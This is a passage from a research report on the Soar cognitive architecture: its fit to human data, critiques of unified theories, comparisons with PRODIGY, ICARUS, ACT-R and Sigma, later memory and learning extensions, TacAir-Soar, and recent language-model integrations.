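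It is also weaker evidence for Soar than for chunking in general. Soar's ordinary learning had no such one percent limit. R1-Soar needed almost no search the second time it configured an order, a much more sudden improvement than people usually show. In 2000, the psychologists Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort questioned the law itself, arguing that an exponential curve describes individual learners better and that averaging several people's results can make them look like a power law.

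### Predicting which problems people find hard

Lewis and colleagues also describe SC-Soar, Tony Simon's model of how people complete a series such as A, B, A, C, A, ?. The model reads each letter and looks for a relationship with at least one other, such as being the same letter or the next one in the alphabet. These relationships may suggest that the pattern repeats every two letters. The model then rereads the series in groups, as AB, AC and A?, and looks for relationships between the groups. It finds that the first letter stays the same while the second moves forward one letter, forms a rule, and tests it against the rest of the series. The rule gives D as the answer. Chunks learned during one reading save some of the work on the next.

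SC-Soar solved ten of the fifteen series from an earlier experiment by Herbert Simon and Kotovsky. The five it failed were among the hardest. For the other ten, the number of decision cycles it took to find the right pattern corresponded closely to how difficult people found the series.

This result is useful because the model had to get relative difficulty right as well as the answers. But it isn't a very demanding test of Soar. Almost any program that works through a series letter by letter needs more steps when the series is more complicated, so a good match in difficulty doesn't show that people use impasses or Soar's kind of memory. A test of Soar's learning would have been more distinctive, but Simon had not yet compared that learning with human data.

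### Does the fit come from Soar or from the modeler?

Every Soar model consists of the architecture and the knowledge that someone added for the task. When a model behaves like a person, critics can reasonably ask whether the architecture or the added knowledge explains the resemblance.

Newell and his coauthors recognized this problem in 1989. They wrote that an architecture that worked perfectly would be invisible, because a person's goals, task and knowledge would determine everything the person did. They proposed looking for the architecture where knowledge is least likely to hide it. Examples are very fast behavior, which leaves little time for strategies, and regularities that appear in almost every task, such as the power law of practice.

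This is a good reply in principle, and it explains why Newell cared so much about reaction times. But the same chapter compares Soar with Act*, John Anderson's architecture, and shows how hard it is to tell the two apart in this way. Act* has separate memories for facts and productions, and its productions become stronger with use, whereas Soar has one long-term memory and its productions have no strength values. Yet both turn a series of steps into a single new rule, so both offer an explanation of why practice makes people faster.

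Cooper and Shallice (1995), in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*, argued more broadly that Newell had no adequate answer to the difficulties that beset the grand psychological theories of the 1930s, or to the problem of "irrelevant specification". A psychological theory may leave many details open, but a computer program can't run until someone fills them in. If the program then matches the data, the match may depend on a detail that the theory doesn't mention. Cooper and Shallice did not think these problems made unified theories impossible.

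The Soar group's best available reply was that a single architecture limits the modeler's freedom. Lewis and colleagues argue that combining several abilities in one model adds constraints. SC-Soar, for example, took its overall structure from NL-Soar and its way of directing attention from earlier work on quick reasoning tasks. A modeler who reuses parts in this way can't adjust each one to suit the latest experiment. But in 1990 the reuse was still limited, and most of the models were separate systems with their own names and knowledge.

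The models also had many adjustable settings. *In Pursuit of Mind* describes software tools that Newell and Thad Polk developed for fitting such models to data and used on models with well over ten billion possible combinations of settings. Only a few settings usually matter for any one task, and the tools could help researchers analyze a model as well as fit it. Still, when a model has that many versions, finding one that behaves like people is impressive only if most conceivable patterns of human behavior would have matched none of them.

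### Could evidence count against the theory?

Newell published his précis in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* alongside commentaries by other researchers. Hunt and Luce criticized Soar in the title of theirs, "SOAR as a world view, not a theory".

The philosopher Suppes, in *Problem spaces, language and connectionism*, admired the book but made a similar objection. He compared the Problem Space Hypothesis to a "particle-space hypothesis" in physics, which would require only that physicists formulate every problem in terms of particles. Physics progresses when someone adds specific assumptions about the particles and applies them in detail. Suppes thought Newell's account lacked too many such details, and that the mind might consist of many separate modules, only a few of which work as problem spaces.

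This objection is strong against the problem-space hypothesis alone, for the reasons given earlier about its descriptive reading, but weaker against Soar as a whole. The claims that a decision takes about a tenth of a second, that people learn from impasses, and that retrieval is automatic are all specific enough for evidence to refute. However, evidence against one of them need not count against problem spaces, because a theorist can change the timing or the learning mechanism and keep the rest.

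Newell was open about working in this way. Laird and Rosenbloom recall his view that researchers should revise a theory to fit contrary evidence where possible, rather than discard it at once. He expected progress to come mostly from competition between theories. Researchers should try to make each theory explain whatever its rivals could, and he compared the result to a high jump in which the bar keeps rising and every newcomer has to clear it to qualify. This gives researchers a reason to improve their theories, but it rewards coverage, which a modeler can extend simply by adding knowledge for another task.

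Suppes also objected that the book treated language only sketchily, although researchers had published more than 10,000 articles on how people acquire it. Animals without language also have many of the human traits that Newell claimed for Soar, such as pursuing goals and being distractible. NL-Soar partly answers the objection about language. By 1990 it covered about three-quarters of the grammar in a standard outline of English, but it could handle the meaning of only simple instructions, and it doesn't explain how a child learns a language.

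Suppes's last criticism was that Soar gave probability no central place, although people face uncertainty whenever they perceive, plan, act or learn. Soar's preferences could rank one option above another, but they couldn't express that it was probably better, or by how much. Suppes thought connectionism, which models the mind with networks of simple units, handled uncertainty more naturally. Newell's reply to the commentators, *SOAR as a unified theory of cognition* (1992), cites work on Neuro-Soar, an attempt to build the architecture from a neural network. But a symbolic architecture built from a neural network can still lack a way to represent degrees of belief, so this work doesn't by itself meet the objection.

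Newell listed requirements for any theory of the mind, such as acting in real time, using language, learning, developing from infancy and living in a social community. In *The Newell Test for a theory of cognition*, Anderson and Lebiere (2003) turned these requirements into a test for grading rival theories. They proposed an objective measure for each one, though they admitted that some measures worked better than others. In their reply to commentators, *Optimism for the future of unified theories* (2004), they described progress as coming closer to meeting these requirements. Such a test can show where a theory falls short, for example on language or development, without refuting it.

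## Which other architectures were built around search?

Soar's designers made many choices at once, so its results don't show which of them mattered. Other architectures share some of these choices but not others. PRODIGY, a planner from Carnegie Mellon, searches on every problem. ICARUS, which Pat Langley and colleagues developed at Stanford, searches only when none of its stored skills apply. ACT-R, John Anderson's theory of the human mind, has no built-in procedure for searching a problem space. With Sigma, Rosenbloom later tried to rebuild Soar's abilities using probability.

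### PRODIGY plans backward from the goal

Jaime Carbonell and Steven Minton created PRODIGY to study how learning could improve planning. A programmer gives it a starting state, a goal and a set of operators, each with the conditions it requires and the effects it has. *Integrating Planning and Learning* (Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues, 1995) describes how the fourth version builds a plan in two parts. The tail contains steps PRODIGY has chosen by working backward from the goal, and the head contains steps it has already carried out in simulation. At each point, PRODIGY either adds a step to the tail to achieve a missing condition, or moves a step whose conditions are met from the tail to the head and updates the simulated state. It stops when the goal holds in that state.

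This process involves many choices, such as which missing condition to work on, which operator to use and which objects to apply it to. PRODIGY usually searches depth-first and backs up when a choice fails. Control rules can select an option, reject it, or prefer it to another. In a machine shop, for example, one rule makes PRODIGY use a suitable drill that is already in the press, and another makes it finish the part in the press before starting a different one.

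These rules resemble Soar's preferences. When its preferences leave a choice open, Soar makes that choice a goal and can use all its knowledge to resolve it. PRODIGY instead falls back on general heuristics to pick an option and detects any mistake later.

PRODIGY also learns in many ways, while Soar had only chunking. Besides explanation-based learning of control rules, it has ALPINE, a module that divides a task into levels of detail so that PRODIGY can outline a plan before filling it in. ANALOGY stores the reasons for each decision in a solved problem and uses them to guide the search on similar problems. Other modules learn about the task itself, whereas chunking in the eight puzzle never changed Soar's model of what its moves would do. OBSERVE infers new operators from an expert's actions, and EXPERIMENT corrects operators whose actual effects differ from the predicted ones.

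The drawback is that the modules did not yet share what they learned. Veloso and colleagues call them "loosely integrated", meaning that they only had the planner and the tasks in common. In an early attempt to combine two of them, described in *Integrating Abstraction and Explanation-Based Learning in PRODIGY*, Knoblock, Minton and Etzioni (1991) found that abstraction and control-rule learning together improved performance more than either alone. Rules learned from an outline were more general because the outline left out details. This suggests separate mechanisms can help one another, but someone has to work out how to connect each pair.

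### One stack of blocks in three systems

A small task shows how the systems differ. Block A is on a table, B is on A, and C is on B. A robot hand can hold one block at a time, and the goal is to have nothing on top of A. The shortest solution is to lift C, put it on the table, and lift B.

Given only its default rules and a description of the task, **Soar** works forward. At first the only legal move is to lift C, so Soar selects it. It can then put C on the table or back on B. No rule ranks these moves, so they tie, and Soar opens a subgoal to try them out. If it tries the table first, it can then lift B or pick up C again. These moves also tie, so Soar opens another subgoal, tries lifting B, finds that this clears A, and prefers that move. The success also settles the earlier choice in favor of the table. Soar then makes the moves, and the chunks it has learned will prevent the same ties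 next time.

**PRODIGY** starts from the goal of clearing A. Lifting B would achieve this, so PRODIGY puts that step in the tail. B must be clear before it can be lifted, so PRODIGY adds the step of lifting C. This step is ready, so PRODIGY simulates it, but the hand is now full and lifting B requires an empty one. PRODIGY adds the step of putting C on the table, simulates it, and then simulates lifting B. The plan is complete before any real block moves, so PRODIGY could have backed up without harm if it had emptied the hand by putting C back on B.

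**ICARUS** first looks for a stored skill that clears a block. If it has none, it reaches an impasse and works backward from the goal by means-ends analysis. To lift B it must clear B, and to clear B it must lift C. But as soon as it finds a step it can take, it carries out that step in the world. It lifts C, detects that its hand is full, puts C on the table, and lifts B. This saves memory, because ICARUS stores only its current goals rather than a whole plan. It is also riskier, because some real actions can't be undone. Langley and Choi (2006), in *Learning Recursive Control Programs from Problem Solving*, have ICARUS restart the problem when it can't undo an action, and avoid the action that caused the trouble.

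PRODIGY and ICARUS always search backward, whereas Soar's direction of search depends on its knowledge. Soar can also do means-ends analysis. If a rule proposed lifting block B because that would clear block A, but Soar couldn't yet lift B, it would reach an impasse and search for a state in which it could.

### ICARUS turns solutions into skills

ICARUS keeps concepts, which describe situations, separate from skills, which bring them about. After solving the problem above, it has learned four skills:

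1. To clear a block that has one free block on it, lift off the upper block.
2. To empty the hand, put down what it holds.
3. To make a block ready to lift, clear it, then empty the hand.
4. To clear a block, make the block above it ready to lift, then lift that block.

The fourth skill uses the third, which may use the fourth again on the next block up. Together, the skills can clear the bottom block of a stack of any height, though ICARUS has encountered only a stack of three. Langley and Choi contrast these skills with the separate control rules that Soar and PRODIGY learn, which guide later searches but don't form a program the system can run.

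They tested this on randomly generated problems with 5 to 30 blocks, giving ICARUS the easiest first, and averaged the results over 200 runs. On the 30-block problems, ICARUS took about 12 cycles with learning and 96 without, and solved 99.5 percent instead of 83 percent. Even with learning, larger problems took more computing time because ICARUS had to match its concepts against more objects.

Results in the card game FreeCell were less clear. Problems with 20 cards often needed a kind of move that hadn't come up before, so ICARUS had to search about as much as it did without learning. With what it had learned by then, it solved about 80 percent of the 24-card problems, compared with about 50 percent without learning. After a few trials in a driving simulator, it could make a right turn with almost no planning, and the skills it had learned also worked on streets with more lanes.

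ICARUS could not learn skills for sliding-tile puzzles such as the eight puzzle, where solving one part means disturbing another. On the Tower of Hanoi, the skills it learned worked in only about half the runs. It also had difficulty with activities that don't aim at a final situation, such as playing a piece on the piano.

Later versions of ICARUS could decide which goals to pursue. According to Choi, in *ICARUS' Implications for the Standard Model of Mind*, ICARUS has long-term knowledge about which top-level goals should be active in a given situation. In early Soar, only impasses could create goals, whereas ICARUS combines search at impasses with a more direct way to adopt goals.

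### ACT-R lets rules compete

Anderson argued in 1993 that problem solving gives human thought its structure, mostly in the form of means-ends analysis. But he thought this line of research had been held back because it couldn't deal with variability and change in behavior. Two people may approach the same problem differently, and so may one person on different days.

ACT-R handles this by giving each rule a number, its *utility*. The system has separate modules for vision, hand movements, goals and memory for facts, and each makes only a small amount of information available to the rules. In 2004, Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, described a cycle of about 50 milliseconds in which several rules may match but only one fires. ACT-R at that time calculated utility as:

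> U = P × G − C + noise

*P* is the estimated probability of reaching the goal if the rule fires, *G* is the value of the goal, and *C* is the expected cost, with value and cost both measured in time. Suppose that clearing A is worth 20 seconds. A rule for lifting the top block might have a 90 percent chance of success and take 4 seconds, for a utility of 14. A rule for remembering how a similar problem went might have an 80 percent chance and take 1 second, for a utility of 15. ACT-R would usually try to remember, but the random noise would sometimes make it lift the block. ACT-R updates its estimates with experience, so its choices change over time.

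ACT-R doesn't need Soar's tie impasse, because it fires the rule with the highest utility. A modeler can write rules that make ACT-R search, and these compete with rules that use remembered answers.

Anderson and colleagues tested ACT-R mainly against human data. In one experiment, people identified a tone by speaking and a position on a screen by pressing a key. The tone task took 445 milliseconds and the position task 279 when people did them separately, and 456 and 283 when they did them together after training. An ACT-R model reproduced this result, with almost no slowdown, because the two tasks needed its central rule system at slightly different times. The model's match to human timing is precise, but the tasks involve almost no problem solving.

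ACT-R's utility mechanism, its standard way of choosing between rules, doesn't always match how people learn. In *Learning to Choose the Most Effective Strategy*, Gray, Schoelles and Sims studied a task in which people copy a pattern of colored blocks and can either look back at it often or memorize more at a time. People changed their strategy after small changes to the task. The standard mechanism failed to reproduce how they learned to do this, so the researchers tried four other ways of counting a strategy's successes and failures.

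### Sigma rebuilds Soar with probabilities

Rosenbloom left Soar in the late 1990s and began Sigma in 2008. In 2013 he told Muehlhauser, in *Paul Rosenbloom on Cognitive Architectures*, that the early versions of Soar, with one kind of memory and one kind of learning, were not enough for a full theory of thought, let alone perception and movement. He looked for a few mechanisms more general than rules and chunking, rather than concluding that an architecture needs many separate parts.

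His choice was the *factor graph*, which breaks a large function into a product of smaller ones. For example, suppose a function of three variables can be written as:

> f(x, y, z) = g(x, y) × h(y, z)

If each variable has ten possible values, a table for *f* needs 1,000 entries, but tables for *g* and *h* need only 100 each. To draw conclusions about *z*, the system can first add up *g* over all values of *x*. It passes on the resulting ten numbers, one for each value of *y*, and combines them with *h*. Such *messages* let it avoid building the large table. A rule can be written as a function that is 1 for allowed combinations and 0 for all others, and a probability can be any number in between. Sigma can therefore represent that B is probably on A, which answers Suppes's complaint that Soar gave probability no central place.

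Sigma still works in problem spaces and reaches an impasse when it can't select its next action, but its preferences are numbers. It learns by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers in its functions in small steps to fit experience. *Cognitive Architecture*, the project's web page at the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, lists demonstrations that include the eight puzzle, part of the game Tetris, recognizing single spoken words from a small vocabulary, and a simulated shoplifter and security guard. This is a wide range for so few mechanisms, though most of the tasks are small.

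Sigma gained probability but lost chunking, Soar's way of turning the result of a search into something it could use immediately. *In Search of Insight* (Rosenbloom, 2025) describes years of failed attempts to add chunking to Sigma. Gradient descent can improve functions that Sigma already has, but it doesn't produce new rules from experience. Rosenbloom also acknowledged in *Lessons from Mapping Sigma onto the Standard Model of the Mind* that Sigma was too slow on complex tasks to complete a cycle in the roughly 50 milliseconds that human thought requires.

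### Did less search mean more generality?

At least one of these systems did without each of the following features of early Soar:

| Feature of early Soar | PRODIGY | ICARUS | ACT-R | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search starts at an impasse | No, it always searches | Yes | No | Yes |
| Knowledge determines the search method | No, it works backward | No, it works backward | Yes | Yes |
| Rules hold all long-term knowledge | No | No | No | No |
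| There is one learning mechanism | No | Yes, in the main version | No | Yes |

None of the four kept all long-term knowledge in rules, which suggests that this was the least useful of the features. There is a better case for impasses, since ICARUS and Sigma both kept them in some form. But Rosenbloom, who developed Sigma, had helped create Soar, and Langley and Choi acknowledged Soar's influence on ICARUS, so neither architecture arrived at impasses independently.

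It is harder to say whether relying less on search made a system more general. ICARUS learned skills by searching, after which it needed much less search and could handle larger problems. But it failed on a type of puzzle that Soar could learn to solve. ACT-R relied least on search and had the most detailed account of perception and timing. However, *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes it as similar in structure to Soar but built mainly to model human behavior, whereas Soar was built mainly to create capable agents. An ACT-R model therefore succeeds when it forgets a step that people also forget, even though the same error would be a failure in an agent.

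Rosenbloom writes that researchers have held several workshops on how to evaluate architectures rigorously, and that none truly succeeded. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (July 2026), Fan and Lan compared the mechanisms of ten families of architectures, including ACT-R, Soar, ICARUS and Sigma, but did not rank their performance. A fair contest would have to give every system the same tasks and starting knowledge. Langley and Choi supplied 41 concepts and 19 basic skills for the driving task alone, and researchers have no agreed way to determine how many Soar rules or Sigma functions would provide the same help.

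## What became of Soar after 1990?

People still use Soar, but it has changed considerably since Newell defended it in 1990. It can control robots, and it has memories and learning mechanisms that the original design lacked.

### The abilities missing in 1987

Laird and colleagues listed six major things that Soar could not yet do in 1987: plan deliberately, acquire tasks automatically, create representations, carry out several kinds of learning, recover from overgeneral chunks, and interact with an external environment. They expected to add most of these abilities without major extensions to the architecture.

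Soar's decision cycle had to change so that Soar could interact with the outside world. According to Laird, each cycle now begins with an input phase that adds perceptions to working memory and ends with an output phase that sends out commands. Soar can also withdraw a proposal when the situation changes. For example, a rule may propose that a robot move forward because its path is clear. If someone then steps in front of the robot, the rule stops matching and the proposal disappears. Soar never needed this for the eight puzzle, because the board changed only when Soar changed it. By 2022 Soar had controlled more than 20 real robots, and some agents had run for 30 days without interruption.

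Soar also learned new tasks from a teacher. In 1993 Scott Huffman's Instructo-Soar learned procedures from English instructions. Its successor, Rosie, which dates from 2011, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including tic-tac-toe, Sudoku and river-crossing problems. The teacher explains the goal, the legal moves, what counts as failure, and terms such as "captured". Rosie generalizes from a single lesson. It also learned to navigate and make deliveries on a mobile robot, and in simulation it learned to patrol rooms and raise an alarm if there was a fire.

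Rosie therefore gets much of its problem space from a conversation, while earlier versions of Soar got it from a programmer. But people had to supply the knowledge that lets Rosie understand the lesson, and Rosie can't handle unrestricted English. Laird concedes that it doesn't get very far without close human guidance.

Soar still has little ability to create new representations. In *Extending the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird (2008) complained that an architecture of this kind was "a prisoner of the original encodings" its programmer had provided. He described a new module that would find regularities in perception and create symbols for them. His 2022 overview doesn't include this module among Soar's learning systems, and it lists learning perceptual categories as a missing ability. Rosie can't form new abstract concepts or operators by itself either.

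Soar's planning improved mainly because Soar gained more ways to predict an action's effects. When it tries out tied operators in a subgoal, it can now use facts, remembered events or mental images as well as rules. In 1995 Doug Pearson's IMPROV program detected when an action didn't have the expected effect and corrected the knowledge responsible. Since 2020, Steven Jones has been working on rules that let an agent learn the effects of actions from its own experience and then plan by means-ends analysis.

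Mazin Assanie dealt with overgeneral chunks by rewriting the chunking mechanism, a project he completed in 2022. Laird says the new version produces rules that are correct relative to the reasoning in the subgoal and as general as possible without being overgeneral. If that reasoning was mistaken, the chunk will still be wrong.

### The simulated pilots of TacAir-Soar

Soar's largest deployment was TacAir-Soar, which flew simulated aircraft in military training exercises. Its developers began work on it in 1992. It had over 4,500 rules, which implemented more than 400 operators, according to Jones and Laird's *Constraints on the Design of a High-Level Model of Cognition* (1997). It could fly most of the missions that the United States military flies in fixed-wing aircraft, according to *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (1998). In a 48-hour exercise in 1997, it flew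 all the American fixed-wing aircraft. The company Soar Technology later developed it further for military customers.

By 2022 TacAir-Soar had more than 8,000 rules. Laird calls it and its helicopter counterpart the largest Soar systems ever built. He presumably means the largest written by hand, since Doorenbos's systems had learned over 100,000 rules by 1993.

TacAir-Soar had to follow long plans and also react within moments. Jones and Laird give the example of a pilot who has decided to destroy a target. This goal leads to the smaller goal of using weapons against the target, which leads in turn to firing a short-range Sidewinder missile. If the target turns, one rule calculates a new attack heading. Another detects that the target is now out of the Sidewinder's range, so a third may propose a longer-range Sparrow missile. A slight turn might change nothing, but a sharp one might make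 the pilot abandon the tactic. Soar suits this work because rules can propose a change at any level of the plan whenever the situation changes.

Nearly all of this behavior came from hand-written knowledge. The developers consulted military experts and documents, which described missions and tactics as hierarchies of goals, and organized the rules the same way. Jones and Laird's account of the pilots' decisions does not rely on chunking or on searching through alternative moves. They left to future work a version that could acquire its expertise automatically.

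To save time, the developers even moved some calculations out of Soar's rules and into the input system, which they had written in C. Calculating the collision course to each target, for example, had taken a lot of matching when rules did it. They also had the pilot give each aircraft on its radar a low, medium or high level of attention, so that the input system calculated only what was needed. They spent several days designing a similar aid for dropping bombs before learning from military experts that real combat aircraft already had one.

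Military experts tested the system by watching how the aircraft maneuvered, used weapons and communicated. They couldn't see its reasoning, so they judged its behavior correct if it fitted a plan that an expert pilot might carry out. This is a reasonable standard for a training exercise, where the trainees also see only the behavior. Meeting it is weak evidence that the program reasons as a pilot does, although Jones and Laird argue that the realistic cockpit and the time pressure left few other workable designs. The simulated pilots' radio language was a large set of templates, which worked between them but broke down with humans, who don't keep to the official phrases.

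TacAir-Soar belongs with the expert systems on Newell's chart of preparation and deliberation. It showed that Soar could combine thousands of independent rules quickly enough to be useful, but it did not test whether search and chunking could produce such expertise.

### More than one memory and one way of learning

Soar went through eight major versions between 1982 and 2007, all with rules as the basis of its long-term knowledge. The difficulties with facts and past events that Rosenbloom and colleagues reported in 1989 came mainly from the principle that all learning happens through chunking. In the early 2000s Laird's group at the University of Michigan began to add other mechanisms, and in 2008 he described the result, Soar 9. All the new parts worked with the older ones, but no single system yet ran all of them at once.

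**Reinforcement learning** adjusts an agent's choices according to the rewards that follow. Besides ranking operators, a rule can now give one a number, which estimates the future reward from choosing it. If several such rules match, Soar adds their numbers. After it applies the operator, it changes the total by:

> change = α × (r + γ × next estimate − current estimate)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *α* controls how fast the system learns, and *γ* sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a robot is approaching an object, and two rules give "move forward fast" the values 3 and 2, for a total of 5. The move brings no immediate reward, but the operator Soar selects next has an estimate of 8. If *α* is 0.1 and *γ* is 0.9, the estimate for "move forward fast" rises by 0.1 × (0 + 7.2 − 5) = 0.22, to 5.22. Over many attempts, the reward for picking up the object affects the estimates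 for earlier and earlier moves.

Soar uses these numbers only if its other preferences leave the choice open. A programmer can therefore write a rule that rejects any move toward an obstacle, and the robot will avoid collisions from the start, whatever rewards it receives.

Laird explains that chunking could not easily have done this because it learns only when there is an impasse and adds new rules without changing old ones, while reinforcement learning has to adjust existing rules after every decision. The two can still work together. A subgoal can produce a first estimate of an operator's value, chunking can store it as a rule, and reinforcement learning can then adjust it.

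**Semantic memory** holds facts, such as the layout of a building or the meaning of a word. To retrieve a fact, a rule places a partial description in working memory, such as a room with a trash can, and Soar finds the best match. Soar favors facts it has used recently or often, and facts connected to what is already in working memory. For example, it is more likely to retrieve the river sense of "bank" when "river" is already in working memory.

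Soar could already memorize facts by data chunking, the method it used to learn the word "gaf". But Laird found this hard to use in new domains. The agent had to interrupt its task and deliberately cause an impasse, and it needed advance knowledge of the kinds of structure the fact might contain. The resulting rule also worked only if the cue matched exactly. Keeping every fact in working memory was impractical too, because it would slow the matching of all the rules. Semantic memory solves these problems, but it still doesn't learn automatically. A programmer can load facts from an existing database, or the agent can deliberately store them.

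**Episodic memory** holds past experiences. At the end of every decision, Soar automatically stores a snapshot of the top level of its working memory, recording only what has changed since the last one. An agent can retrieve an episode from a partial description, then replay what happened next. This lets a robot recall where it last saw an object, or infer an action's effects from past cases. Retrieving old episodes takes gradually more computation as more accumulate.

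**Mental imagery** lets Soar work with shapes and positions directly. It can imagine a vehicle moving along a path and check whether it would hit anything. When a robot's arm hides a block from its camera, Soar can keep track of where the block must be. Laird reports that imagery made some spatial problems orders of magnitude faster to solve. He also says that it allows reasoning that is impossible with symbols alone, such as finding which capital letters are symmetrical about a vertical line. This second claim seems too strong, and the case for imagery is better made on efficiency, since a program could find the symmetrical letters from a sufficiently detailed symbolic description of each one.

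With these additions, Soar no longer had a single long-term memory or a single learning mechanism. Rules no longer have to hold all of its knowledge, but they still control everything it does, because the other memories affect its decisions only by putting information into working memory, where rules can match it.

The additions also interacted with chunking in the way the Soar group had feared in 1989. Chunking assumes that a subgoal would produce the same result if Soar repeated it. Choices based on numerical estimates are partly random, so Soar doesn't build chunks from subgoals that used them. Laird says there are plans to allow such chunks once experience shows they are very likely to be correct.

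Laird blamed the long delay on the tasks researchers had chosen. Most work on cognitive architectures had used short tasks like those in a psychology laboratory, in which people have little need to remember their own past. An agent that operates in an environment for weeks needs such memories.

### What happened to problem spaces?

Problem spaces also became less prominent. The decision procedure now selects only operators, not problem spaces or states. Working memory has no fixed format for goals or operators, apart from the preferences Soar uses to choose between operators.

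Soar still has states and operators, so one can describe its behavior as movement through a problem space. That space is now just the operators that the rules propose in the current state, and Soar doesn't choose it as a unit. An agent that needs to decide how to formulate a problem has to do so by choosing between operators or by working in a subgoal.

Soar's search has changed less. When operators tie, Soar can still look ahead in a subgoal, and the search method still depends on the knowledge available. But agents no longer use subgoals mainly for search. They can also resolve an impasse by looking up a fact, recalling an episode, consulting an image or asking a person. If time is short, they can stop deliberating and choose at random.

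### The Common Model of Cognition

By 2017 Soar had become similar enough to ACT-R and Sigma for Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom to write down what the three architectures had in common. They called this the Standard Model of the Mind, and later the Common Model of Cognition. It has a working memory, separate long-term memories for procedures and facts, and modules for perception and movement. It runs in cycles of about 50 milliseconds and selects one action in each. Complex behavior comes from many such cycles, with no separate module for planning. The model leaves out problem spaces and impasses, two of Soar's most distinctive ideas. In 2025 and 2026 Laird, Lebiere, Rosenbloom and Andrea Stocco published proposals to add metacognition, or reasoning about one's own reasoning, which Soar does through its impasses.

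### Joining Soar to language models

Soar has always depended on people to write its rules and define its problem spaces. Language models offer another source for both, and several groups have tried to use them.

In 2024, James Kirk, Robert Wray, Peter Lindes and Laird published work in which a Soar agent learned household tasks, such as tidying a kitchen, by asking a language model what to do. The agent requested several answers and checked whether it could understand each one and carry it out in its surroundings. It then asked the model to repair the faulty answers and chose among the results. It completed 77 to 94 percent of the tasks without human supervision, and all of them when a person could approve or reject its choices. The language model supplied knowledge that a teacher would have had to give Rosie, but the agent still needed its own knowledge to judge the answers.

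The same year, Wray, Kirk and Laird used language models to formulate problems. Their system takes an ordinary English description of a type of problem and produces a definition of the problem space, including its states, operators and goal. A system such as Soar can then solve particular problems of that type with weak methods. In 1976, Newell and Simon had called the origin of problem spaces a frontier of research, and this work directly tries to automate the creation of those spaces. Wray and his colleagues called their results preliminary.

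NL2GenSym, which Yuan and colleagues presented in 2025, goes a step further and writes the Soar rules. One language model proposes rules from a description in ordinary language, Soar runs them, and another model uses the outcome to suggest corrections. On a set of water-jug puzzles, which require measuring out an amount of water with jugs of different sizes, it produced working rules more than 86 percent of the time. It also wrote rules for guiding the search, with which Soar needed on average about twice the minimum number of decisions, roughly a thousandth of what it needed without them. This greatly reduces both hand-coding and search. But the water-jug task was already among Soar's small test puzzles in 1987, and language models' training data probably includes many solutions to it, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on unfamiliar tasks.

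CogRec, also from 2025, recommends products and queries a language model when it reaches a Soar impasse, where its rules don't settle what to recommend. Chunking turns the answer into a new rule, so CogRec can handle similar cases later without querying the model. Its developers report better accuracy than competing systems on three public datasets. This is a natural use of Soar's design, because an impasse marks a point where knowledge is missing, but the answer now comes from another system's training instead of Soar's own search. If the model's answer is wrong, chunking can make the mistake permanent, so the checks in Kirk and colleagues' system would be useful here too.

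### Soar in 2026

Soar remains an active project, though a small one. The project's publication list, University of Michigan's *Publications*, had 17 entries for 2025 and four for 2026 as of July 2026. Many come from other groups, which have used Soar for drones, factory assistance and lane changes by self-driving cars. One 2026 paper translates Soar models so that a program called PRISM can check the probability of different outcomes. The schedule for University of Michigan's *45th Soar Workshop* (2025) includes an update on the software and a talk on new algorithms for its reinforcement learning.

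In 2022 Laird rated Soar on fifteen abilities that he considered important for human-like agents. He gave it a "yes" on eight, including acting in real time and reasoning about the past and future, and a "partial" on five, including language and learning. He gave it a "no" on the other two, a sense of self and common sense. Newell had given Soar a "yes" for learning in 1990, but Laird lowered the rating because Soar's agents don't learn new tasks from scratch.

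The table compares the eleven hypotheses of 1987 with the architecture Laird described in 2022. The verdicts are this report's interpretation of the two designs, not Laird's.

| Hypothesis of 1987 | Verdict | What Soar does now |
|---|---|---|
| Physical symbol system | Kept | Most knowledge is symbolic, with numbers and images added |
| Goal structure | Changed | Goals still guide behavior, but have no fixed format |
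| Uniform elementary representation | Changed | Facts and episodes share one format, but images have their own |
| Problem space | Changed | States and operators remain, but Soar no longer selects a problem space |
| Production system | Dropped | Facts, episodes and images have memories of their own |
| Universal subgoaling | Kept | Proposing, choosing or applying an operator can lead to a subgoal |
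| Automatic subgoaling | Changed | Impasses still create subgoals, but agents can also store and retrieve goals |
| Control knowledge | Kept | Any number of rules can affect a choice, now with numerical estimates too |
| Weak methods | Changed | They remain available, but TacAir-Soar relied on specific knowledge |
| Weak-method emergence | Kept | The form of look-ahead search still depends on the available knowledge |
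| Uniform learning | Dropped | Chunking works alongside reinforcement learning and episodic learning |

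## Why did search-based architectures not reach general intelligence?

People still use Soar after more than forty years, and it has flown simulated aircraft, run robots for weeks and learned dozens of games from a teacher. But learning did not make it more general. However many rules it learned, it could take on a new kind of task only after someone had programmed or taught it to do so.

In 1989, Rosenbloom and colleagues defined a system's intelligence as how well it applies its knowledge to the tasks within its scope, and its generality as the range of situations, goals and knowledge it can deal with. By these definitions, chunking made Soar more intelligent within a task but hardly more general. They judged that Soar had made significant progress on tasks, problem-solving methods and learning, and some progress on dealing with the outside world, but that there was "an unclear situation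 in the area of knowledge".

Soar's founders planned to approach general intelligence gradually by replicating classic AI results one after another (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 1991, *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture*). By then Soar had used more than 30 search methods, and programs written in it could configure computers, design algorithms, diagnose illnesses, schedule jobs in a workshop and stack blocks with a robot arm. But these were separate programs with their own knowledge, so adding a new one did not make the others broader.

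There are at least seven explanations for this, each based on an obstacle. If an explanation is correct, breadth should grow once researchers remove its obstacle. They have since removed several of these obstacles, at least partly, so we can check whether breadth grew.

### Slow matching

In 1991 Soar could store thousands of chunks and made about ten decisions per second on a workstation. The main bottleneck was matching rules. The founders hoped that faster machines, better algorithms and parallel computers would raise the limit on Soar's memory by several orders of magnitude within a few years. One attempt on the Connection Machine, which had tens of thousands of simple processors, failed because matching everything in parallel could take an exponential amount of computer memory.

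Slow rule matching explains why some users had to turn learning off, but it doesn't explain why Soar was narrow when learning was on. By 1993 Doorenbos had systems with over 100,000 learned rules. If matching had been the main obstacle, these systems should have started to take on new kinds of tasks. Instead they learned more about the tasks they already had. Dispatcher-Soar's 10,000 new rules, for example, all came from working out how to get messages to people in one organization.

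### Is thinking mostly reaction?

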